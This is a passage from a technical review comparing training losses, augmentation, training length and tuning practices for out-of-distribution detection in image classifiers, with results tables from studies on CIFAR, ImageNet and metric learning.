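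Genç and colleagues chose λ by accuracy on known classes, so it may not be the best value for detecting novel ones. They did not measure how tight the clusters were or report results for a prototype network trained without the centre term. The prototype results therefore show that this loss, at these weights and with these scores, did not improve on cross-entropy, but not what stronger tightening would do.

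Genç and colleagues left out SupCon and CIDER because they excluded losses that need special augmentation, large batches or extra regularization, which would break the common training recipe. This makes the test of older losses fairer, but it provides little evidence about SupCon and CIDER, the two most discussed losses.

### Six losses without a clustering term

Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, controlled their comparison even more strictly, using the same architecture, optimizer, augmentation and two detection scores for every loss. None of the six losses in their detection test pulls features together, so the test shows how much detection performance can change when only the classification loss formula changes.

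Their own loss, GenCE, divides the probability for an image's correct class by the total probability that the network gives that class across the batch:

L_i = −log [ p(y_i | x_i) / Σ_j p(y_i | x_j) ]

Here y_i is the correct class of image x_i, and j runs over the whole batch, including i. Doubling the "cat" probability of every image would not change the loss on a cat image. Like SupCon, GenCE makes each image's loss depend on the rest of the batch, but it uses class probabilities instead of distances between features.

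The table gives AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and scored by entropy, averaged over five runs. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100, and the far-OOD images show house numbers.

| Loss | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 86.24 ± 0.47 | 88.40 ± 3.43 |
| Focal loss | 86.36 ± 0.62 | 87.57 ± 3.20 |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 86.60 ± 0.62 | 90.41 ± 2.09 |
| Mean absolute error | 86.18 ± 0.20 | 91.61 ± 1.00 |
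| Brier loss (squared error) | 86.79 ± 0.17 | 93.84 ± 0.50 |
| GenCE | 87.22 ± 0.11 | 94.87 ± 1.33 |

The best and worst losses differ by one point on CIFAR-100 images and by seven on house numbers. Replacing entropy with MSP lowers every result by at most 0.54 points, so these two scores are too similar to show how each loss would do with a distance-based score.

CIDER's far-OOD gains in the OpenOOD benchmark came mostly from images of house numbers, and losses with no clustering term can evidently produce gains of similar size on the same kind of image. Cross-entropy's result on house numbers also varied by several points between runs, so a researcher who trains each network only once could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the loss.

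### SupCon with few training images

Zhan and colleagues tested SupCon, but only for accuracy. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on 2,000 images per dataset, or 200 per class for CIFAR-10 and 20 per class for the other two. Mini-ImageNet is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Training data | Cross-entropy | SupCon | GenCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72.51 | 69.48 | 76.61 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.15 | 23.44 | 32.06 |
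| Mini-ImageNet | 24.91 | 20.50 | 27.75 |

SupCon trailed cross-entropy by three to eight points. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of images per class, since SupCon learns by comparing images that share a label. With their default batch of 100, a CIFAR-100 image would have only about one other image of its class in the batch, and often none. A CIFAR-10 image would have about ten, and the gap was smallest on that dataset.

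SupCon may also have trained without MixUp and CutMix, two augmentations that help most when data are scarce, which could have favoured cross-entropy. Both were in the common recipe, but they blend labels, and Zhan and colleagues say that SupCon doesn't support softened labels. This is a limit of the standard version, since Bahavan and colleagues adapted SupCon to softened labels in the experiments described earlier.

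These results would imply worse detection from SupCon only if detection followed accuracy, which it doesn't in many of the networks discussed so far. The results do suggest that SupCon is a risky default with a few dozen images per class, as when a hospital needs to classify a rare disease.

### Training images from a single visual domain

Two studies measured detection for SupCon and cross-entropy with the same two scores. Both trained models on images from one setting at a time, such as satellite photographs or tissue slides, and held out about a third of that setting's classes. The detector then had to reject images from the held-out classes and images from other settings, such as digits and street scenes.

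The first study, by Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, gives a formal version of the argument described earlier, that class labels don't teach a network to keep features that identify the shared setting. The paper treats training as minimizing

I(x; z) − βI(z; y)

where I(x; z) is the information that the features z contain about the image x, I(z; y) is the information they contain about the label y, and β sets the trade-off between the two. A network that minimizes this quantity while keeping everything it needs for the labels retains no information about the shared setting. Neither cross-entropy nor SupCon minimizes this quantity directly, so the theorem describes an extreme case. But both losses learn only from class labels, so the argument applies to SupCon as well as to cross-entropy.

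In their follow-up study, discussed earlier for its case against collapse, Yang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight datasets. The table gives average AUROC for ResNet-50 networks. The 2025 averages cover ten datasets and exclude a collection of rock photographs that Yang and colleagues treat as an outlier.

| Study and score | Held-out classes, cross-entropy | Held-out classes, SupCon | Other settings, cross-entropy | Other settings, SupCon |
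|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Mahalanobis | 78.4 | 78.9 | 94.4 | 87.6 |
| 2025, KNN | 76.1 | 78.0 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| 2026, Mahalanobis | 72.35 | 60.15 | 91.21 | 85.85 |
| 2026, KNN | 72.18 | 72.68 | 87.44 | 82.66 |

In all four comparisons, SupCon was three to seven points worse at rejecting images from other settings. On held-out classes, it did slightly better in three comparisons and much worse in the fourth.

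The 2026 results on held-out classes show why it matters to test several scores, because SupCon looked helpful with KNN but seriously harmful with Mahalanobis. Cross-entropy had almost the same AUROC with both scores, while SupCon's differed by more than 12 points. With KNN, SupCon lowered FPR95 (defined as in OpenOOD) from cross-entropy's 70.28% to 64.68%, but with Mahalanobis it raised FPR95 from 70.12% to 80.76%.

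The 2025 study trained the two networks very differently. The cross-entropy network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet and trained for another 300 epochs, while the SupCon network started from random weights and trained for 500. ImageNet's variety could help a network recognise that a digit or a street scene is not a satellite photograph, and one of the novel test sets, Tiny ImageNet, is drawn from ImageNet itself. Cross-entropy's advantage in other settings may therefore come from its starting weights. The study also set SupCon's temperature to 0.5, well above the more common 0.1, and reports no search over other values.

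The same bias makes SupCon's small gains on held-out classes more interesting, because it achieved them without pretraining. But in the 2025 study, SupCon's best score on those classes was 78.9%, compared with 78.4% for cross-entropy, and differences in epochs, starting weights and temperature could account for a gap that small. SupCon's Mahalanobis result also fell from 78.9% to 60.15% between the studies, and the change of datasets alone probably doesn't explain so large a drop.

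Yang and colleagues got a much larger improvement in 2025 by keeping both losses unchanged and adding a filter. The filter uses features from the large vision model DINOv2 to reject images unlike the training images, then passes the rest to the ordinary detector. With KNN, it lowered FPR95 on other settings from 25.8% to 2.5% for cross-entropy and from 32.9% to 3.2% for SupCon. FPR95 on held-out classes changed little, at 64.3% for cross-entropy and 63.8% for SupCon. With the filter, the choice of loss made almost no difference.

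### Larger grids of networks and scores

Krumpl and colleagues tested the widest range of combinations, applying 21 scores to each of the 56 ResNet-50 networks described earlier. They used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its sources. The kind of novel image accounted for 34% of it. The pairing of network and score accounted for another 21%, beyond what the average quality of the network and the average quality of the score explained. Each of those averages accounted for much less. When the researchers left out near-OOD images, on which all the scores perform poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

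SupCon was one of the 56 networks, but most of the others differed in augmentation or other parts of the training recipe. The 21% therefore measures how strongly scores depend on training as a whole, and how much of it comes from the loss is unknown. The result does show that a ranking of losses under one score may not hold under another. GRAM, which uses feature statistics, and fDBD, which uses distances to the boundaries between classes, are safer choices for such comparisons. They lost only about two points of AUROC on average when Krumpl and colleagues moved from the original network to the others.

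Claros Olivares and Brockmeier, in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) that they trained from scratch and a vision transformer that they fine-tuned after large-scale pretraining. They used three training schemes that teach a classifier to estimate its own confidence or to abstain, none of which tightens clusters.

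For each combination of training data, scheme and novel dataset, they ranked the scores from best to worst. They used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance, and follow-up tests to find which scores tied for first place. On VGG-13, scores based on logits, such as energy and MLS, were among the best for near-OOD images. When the novel images were less similar to the training images, scores based on the geometry of the features did best. One of these, CTM, compares an image with the typical features of each class and did especially well with 200 classes. So class clusters can be useful for detection even when no term in the loss creates them. On the transformer, CTM mattered less, and the most consistent scores were GradNorm, which uses gradients, and a score that measures how well the features can be reconstructed from a compressed version.

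Claros Olivares and Brockmeier conclude that the learned feature space matters more for detection than the sophistication of the score. Their results clearly show that the best score depends on the network, but the broader conclusion is harder to support with their method. They rank scores within each combination, which removes any overall difference between networks. If one network had an AUROC ten points higher than another with every score, the scores would rank identically on both. The two networks in the study also differ in architecture and pretraining, not only in their features, so Claros Olivares and Brockmeier cannot say which of these changed the ranking.

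## Training length, augmentation and tuning as rival explanations

Augmentation alone can raise a cross-entropy network's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by four points, about twice the gap between cross-entropy and CIDER with KNN on the same test. Training length and tuning can matter at least as much, but researchers have rarely varied them separately from the loss. SupCon's results also depend heavily on its settings. When a second group trained it with larger batches, it nearly matched CIDER under one detection score.

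### Augmentation

Contrastive recipes usually include stronger augmentation than ordinary classifier training. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained their SupCon network on two copies of each image, with random crops, flips, colour changes and greyscale conversion. They fine-tuned a cross-entropy network from DINOv2 with only crops and flips. Random colour changes discourage a network from relying on colour, which could affect detection under any loss.

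Zhang and colleagues kept the cross-entropy loss and tried six augmentation methods on ImageNet:

- StyleAugment repaints images in other visual styles.
- RandAugment applies randomly chosen distortions.
- AugMix blends an image with distorted copies of itself.
- DeepAugment passes images through a second network with disturbed weights.
- PixMix mixes each image with another picture.
- RegMixup trains on both ordinary and blended images.

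The table gives the change in near-OOD AUROC, in points, compared with ordinary training. The ASH score discards most of an image's features before computing the logits.

| Augmentation | ImageNet-200, MSP | ImageNet-200, ASH | ImageNet-1K, MSP | ImageNet-1K, ASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleAugment | −2.35 | −1.73 | −0.24 | +0.04 |
| RandAugment | −0.17 | −0.82 | +0.58 | +1.64 |
| AugMix | +0.15 | +0.49 | +1.47 | +3.99 |
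| DeepAugment | −1.95 | −1.77 | +0.65 | +0.97 |
| PixMix | −1.19 | −1.02 | +0.84 | +0.75 |
| RegMixup | +0.79 | −3.00 | +1.02 | +0.28 |

On ImageNet-1K, AugMix raised AUROC from 76.02% to 77.49% with MSP and from 78.17% to 82.16% with ASH. The last figure is the best near-OOD result in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied images makes a network rely less on incidental patterns that novel images may share.

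On ImageNet-200, most of the augmentations made near-OOD detection worse. StyleAugment and DeepAugment also lowered accuracy, by 3.0 and 1.4 points, so weaker classifiers may explain part of their drop in detection. RegMixup's drop is harder to explain this way, because it gave the most accurate network, at 87.25%, and the largest drop in detection with ASH.

On far-OOD images for ImageNet-1K, the effect of augmentation depended on the detection score. All six augmentations raised AUROC with MSP, by up to 1.4 points. With ASH, only AugMix raised it, by 0.3 points, while PixMix lowered it by 3.6 points.

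The ImageNet-1K results may reflect differences in training length as well as augmentation, because Zhang and colleagues used networks released by other researchers where they could. The ImageNet-200 networks are easier to compare because the benchmark's default there is a common 100-epoch recipe.

Augmentation had its largest effect in the "full-spectrum" test, where a detector must accept corrupted and redrawn images of known classes. In that test, AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC from 61.21% to 69.66% with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with a stored template for each class. Augmentation can therefore raise the AUROC of a template-based score by more than eight points with no change in the loss.

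These experiments don't cover the mix of colour changes and greyscale that contrastive recipes use, or the CIFAR datasets, where SupCon and CIDER made their largest reported gains. How much of those gains comes from augmentation is still unknown.

### Training length

Longer training could improve detection by raising accuracy and giving the features more time to form tight clusters. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a longer training recipe raised far-OOD AUROC by nine points for cross-entropy and five for ARPL+CS. That recipe also changed the learning-rate schedule, so length may not explain the whole gain.

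The closest matched comparison for SupCon comes from Vapsi, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Hypercone Assisted Contour Generation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs with SupCon, and trained cross-entropy networks that they describe as identical apart from the loss. They were testing whether their new detection score works with either loss, so they discuss how detection scores rank within each loss, not which loss is better.

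The same training recipe also doesn't suit both losses equally well. Vapsi and colleagues used batches of 2,000 images and a starting learning rate of 0.5, a common choice for contrastive losses but five times the rate in CIDER's cross-entropy baseline. It is unclear from their description whether the cross-entropy networks also trained on two views of each image.

Separating the effect of training length from the effect of the loss would take at least four networks, with cross-entropy and SupCon each trained once on a short schedule and once on a long one, all using the same two-view augmentation. None of the detection studies discussed so far includes all four.

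### SupCon with different settings

Vapsi and colleagues' SupCon results are comparable with those in the CIDER paper, because both groups trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs and used the same five kinds of novel image. The table shows average FPR95 with and without LSUN, the scene dataset that contributed most to CIDER's lead. For SupCon, the Mahalanobis columns use a version of the score called SSD+.

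| Network | Batch size | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, no LSUN | KNN | KNN, no LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon, Ming and colleagues | 512 | 67.16 | 64.10 | 60.22 | 63.03 |
| SupCon, Vapsi and colleagues | 2,000 | 48.11 | 52.75 | 56.50 | 58.23 |
| CIDER, Ming and colleagues | 512 | 44.39 | 52.73 | 46.89 | 54.57 |

With the Mahalanobis score, SupCon's gap to CIDER shrinks from 23 points to under four, and it disappears without LSUN. With KNN, CIDER still leads by almost ten points, or by under four without LSUN. A researcher who compared CIDER only with the first SupCon network would therefore credit CIDER's loss with a gain that SupCon can partly match under other settings.

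Batch size may not be the reason, because Ming and colleagues found that CIDER outperformed SupCon at every batch size they tried. The two groups may also have differed in other details, such as the version of LSUN they used or the layer they took features from.

The improvement was limited to far-OOD images. On CIFAR-10, a near-OOD set, Vapsi and colleagues' SupCon network had an AUROC of 73.55% with SSD+, compared with 77.15% for plain MSP.

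### CIDER's sensitivity to its settings

Ming and colleagues found that CIDER needs both a high starting learning rate and a low temperature to work well. It was less sensitive to the weight on its compactness term, and results were fairly stable for weights between 0.5 and 2. The KNN score also gave similar results for values of k from 10 to 500.

The prototype update rate α worked best at 0.95 or above on CIFAR-10 but at 0.5 on CIFAR-100. This may be partly because the same α has a different effect when there are more classes.

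Each training view moves its class prototype, so after n views of a class, the old prototype keeps roughly αⁿ of its weight. A batch of 512 images with two views each contains about 102 views per class on CIFAR-10 but about 10 on CIFAR-100. With α = 0.95, the old prototype keeps about 0.5% of its weight after one batch on CIFAR-10, but 59% on CIFAR-100. Lowering α to 0.5 reduces the CIFAR-100 figure to about 0.1%.

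A value of α that works on CIFAR-10 therefore makes the prototypes follow changes in the network much more slowly on a dataset with more classes. On a 200-class dataset with batches of 256, α = 0.95 would leave 88% of the old prototype after each batch. This might have contributed to CIDER's unstable ImageNet-200 results in OpenOOD, but Zhang and colleagues don't report the α they used.

### Choosing settings on the test images

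Ming and colleagues followed common practice when they compared values of α on the five novel test sets. Zhang and colleagues list several earlier papers that tuned on novel test images, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score.

Such a search can produce an apparent gain by chance alone. Suppose ten settings are equally good, with a true AUROC of 85%, and measurements vary with a standard deviation of one point. The best of the ten results will average about 86.5%. An equally good baseline measured once will average 85%, so the new method will appear to lead by about 1.5 points. CIDER's published AUROC lead over SupCon on CIFAR-100 is about the same size.

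CIDER's headline result was probably not just a lucky run, because its average over three runs was almost the same. But the chosen α may still suit the five test sets better than it suits novel images in general.

Researchers can reduce this problem by picking settings with validation images from one group of novel classes, then testing once on another group. A setting that happens to suit only the first group gains no advantage in the final result. Retraining at the chosen setting with new random seeds also removes the advantage of having picked a network that did well by chance.

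OpenOOD does not completely separate its validation and test data. For ImageNet, the novel validation images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of that dataset is in the final test. The classes differ, but tuning could still favour a detector that responds to the style of OpenImage-O images.

### Few runs and different measures

Three runs per loss, the usual number in OpenOOD, can detect only fairly large differences. If results vary with a standard deviation of one point, as CIDER's AUROC did on CIFAR-100, the three-run averages of two equally good losses can differ by up to 1.6 points by chance (the 95% range). With ten runs each, that range falls to 0.9 points. The first version of OpenOOD used only one run.

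Which network looks better can also depend on the measure. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison of ResNet-50 networks, SupCon and the "A3" recipe tied on average AUROC, but SupCon was nine points better on FPR95.

### Earlier cases in metric learning

Researchers had already faced the same problem in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together, often for image search. *Unbiased Evaluation of Deep Metric Learning Algorithms* (2019) compared losses under the same constraints and found that they did not rank in the expected order. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) also gave every loss the same tuning effort.

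Musgrave and colleagues trained on half the classes of three datasets and tested on the other half. For each loss, they used an automated search to try 50 combinations of settings, scoring each on validation classes that were absent from training. They then ran training ten more times with each loss's best settings. They used the same pre-trained network, batch size and augmentation throughout.

The table shows how often a test image's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, for six of their 13 losses.

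| Loss | Year | Birds | Cars | Online products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.13 | 81.78 | 73.12 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.24 | 79.13 | 72.65 |
| NT-Xent | 2016 | 66.61 | 80.99 | 74.22 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 65.65 | 83.16 | 75.67 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.50 | 85.44 | 76.20 |
| MultiSimilarity | 2019 | 65.04 | 85.14 | 74.50 |

Many papers had reported relative improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss. In this retest, ArcFace outperformed the contrastive loss by about 4% on cars and products and did slightly worse on birds.

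Much of the published progress came from weak baselines. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs and set the triplet margin to 1, when the best value is about 0.1. Later papers kept citing that implementation's results. One widely cited paper also compared its method on a ResNet-50 with older methods on GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet-50 scored 48.7% on birds and GoogleNet scored 41.1%.

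Two of the losses are close to the ones in dispute here. Normalized softmax is cross-entropy with rescaled features and weights, as in the first four steps from cross-entropy to CIDER's compactness term. NT-Xent is closely related to SupCon. Normalized softmax did better than NT-Xent on cars and products but worse on birds.

The contrastive loss still beat triplet loss on birds by almost four points, many times the uncertainty from repeated runs. Image search also differs from detection because the network has to tell novel classes apart from one another.

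*Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) later used the networks that Musgrave and colleagues had trained and repeated their conclusion that flaws or changes in evaluation had often made new methods look better than they were.

### Earlier cases in classification and failure detection

Better training also improved an ordinary ImageNet classifier. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained a plain ResNet-50 with newer optimization and augmentation methods. They raised its accuracy to 80.4%, about four points higher than with the original recipe, without changing the architecture or adding images. They released their settings and networks as better baselines for later work.

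Krumpl and colleagues found that heavily revised training recipes from the same software library, timm, were poor baselines for novel-class detection. Tuning cross-entropy for accuracy alone can therefore make it a weaker baseline for detection.

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) studied the broader task of flagging any image that a classifier gets wrong, which includes novel images and misclassified images of known classes. Their main measure, AURC, is the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better.

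None of the tested methods beat the simple softmax baselines across the full range of errors. On wildlife photographs from familiar conditions, the MSP baseline had an AURC of 62.3 (multiplied by 1,000; lower is better). ConfidNet, which adds a network that predicts the probability of the correct class, had 143.

The baseline, MSP, did less well on novel classes alone. When a CIFAR-100 classifier had to reject Tiny ImageNet images, MSP had an AURC of 321, compared with 270 for MLS (lower is better). Jaeger and colleagues' result is therefore a better reason to include simple baselines than to expect them to perform best at novelty detection.

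*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros Olivares and Brockmeier) describes a 2024 proposal by Traub and colleagues to replace AURC with AUGRC. AURC takes the error rate among accepted images and averages it over thresholds, while AUGRC averages accepted errors as a share of all images. If a classifier accepts ten of 100 images and gets one of those ten wrong, the error rate among accepted images is 10%, but accepted errors are only 1% of all images.

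### Fine-tuning pre-trained networks

Many researchers now start from a large pre-trained network, which already has useful features before training on the known classes begins, so the loss may matter less. Zhang and colleagues added only a linear classifier to DINOv2 and left its features unchanged. This model beat an ordinary transformer of the same size in every ImageNet-1K detection test, so good detection doesn't require a cluster-tightening loss at the fine-tuning stage. They did not test whether such a loss would improve it further.

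Ming and colleagues did find a difference between losses when they fine-tuned a ResNet-34 pre-trained on ImageNet. They trained its last block and a projection head for ten epochs on 100 ImageNet classes. CIDER beat SupCon on all four novel datasets with the KNN score, but the comparison did not include cross-entropy. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies discussed so far fine-tunes the same general-purpose model, such as DINOv2 or CLIP, with both cross-entropy and a cluster-tightening loss.

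Pre-training can also expose a network to the "novel" classes, as it did for the transformer in Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet test. OpenOOD's SSB-hard set carries the same risk, because its 980 classes come from ImageNet-21K. Krumpl and colleagues used only networks trained on ImageNet-1K to avoid this problem.

Leakage of this kind could distort a comparison of losses even if both start from the same network. A loss that changes the features less during fine-tuning may preserve more of what the network learned about the novel classes in pre-training. A lower learning rate or more frozen layers could have the same effect, so a researcher could mistake gentler fine-tuning for a better loss.

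However, leakage does not always help. Jaeger and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer pre-trained on ImageNet, which includes the classes in Tiny ImageNet. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and MSP as the score, the transformer's AURC on Tiny ImageNet was 208, slightly worse than the 198 of a small convolutional network without that pre-training. The transformer did better on house numbers, with 404 against the small network's 429.

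Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can weaken the MSP baseline on such networks. Standard 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so if two images have top probabilities of 1 − 10⁻⁹ and 1 − 10⁻¹², both round to 1 and MSP can no longer rank them. On CIFAR-10, this rounding affected 82% of the transformer's predictions. The AUROC for telling its correct predictions from its errors was 85.85% with 32-bit numbers and 94.90% with 64-bit.

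The small convolutional network lost almost nothing, because its probabilities were rarely so close to 1. Jaeger and colleagues measured this effect on known images, so its size for novel ones is uncertain. But this effect alone could make cross-entropy look worse than it is in a study that fine-tunes a transformer and compares MSP with a distance score. MLS avoids the problem by using the logits directly.

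### What counts as an equal budget

Training every loss for the same number of epochs may be unfair to contrastive losses, because SupCon usually needs long training and could look worse than it is after only 100 epochs. The equal-epoch comparison by Genç and colleagues doesn't settle the matter, since it left out SupCon and CIDER.

This objection justifies giving SupCon 500 epochs, but not stopping cross-entropy after 100 or 200. A researcher can train a model with each loss until it stops improving. Musgrave and colleagues used a similar rule, ending each run when validation accuracy levelled off.

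How many epochs of cross-entropy match 500 epochs of CIDER depends heavily on the unit used to measure the training budget. The table gives the equivalents for a CIFAR dataset, assuming batches of 512 images with two views each for CIDER and batches of 128 with one view each for cross-entropy. The training times come from Zou and colleagues' measurements of 131 seconds per epoch for CIDER and 41 for cross-entropy.

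| What is equal | Matching epochs of cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | 125 |
| Epochs | 500 |
| Image views | 1,000 |
| Training time | about 1,600 |

In the original CIDER comparison, which trained cross-entropy for 100 or 200 epochs, the two methods had roughly the same number of weight updates but very different training times. The number of updates alone is a poor measure of training length, because each CIDER update uses eight times as many image views as a cross-entropy update.

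Cross-entropy might not benefit much from training for 1,600 epochs. In Vaze and colleagues' TinyImageNet experiments, going from 100 to 200 epochs with a better schedule added 5.2 points of AUROC, but going from 200 to 600 with restarts added only 1.6. If cross-entropy levels off below SupCon with the same augmentation, more training cannot explain the remaining gap.

CIDER has a temperature, a loss weight and a prototype update rate to tune as well as the learning rate, while cross-entropy has options such as label smoothing that can help or harm detection. A fair experiment would give each loss the same number of tuning runs at several training lengths, choose settings on novel classes kept out of the final test, and retrain with the best settings using new seeds. Plotting detection against training time would then show whether one loss is better throughout or only reaches its best result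 sooner.
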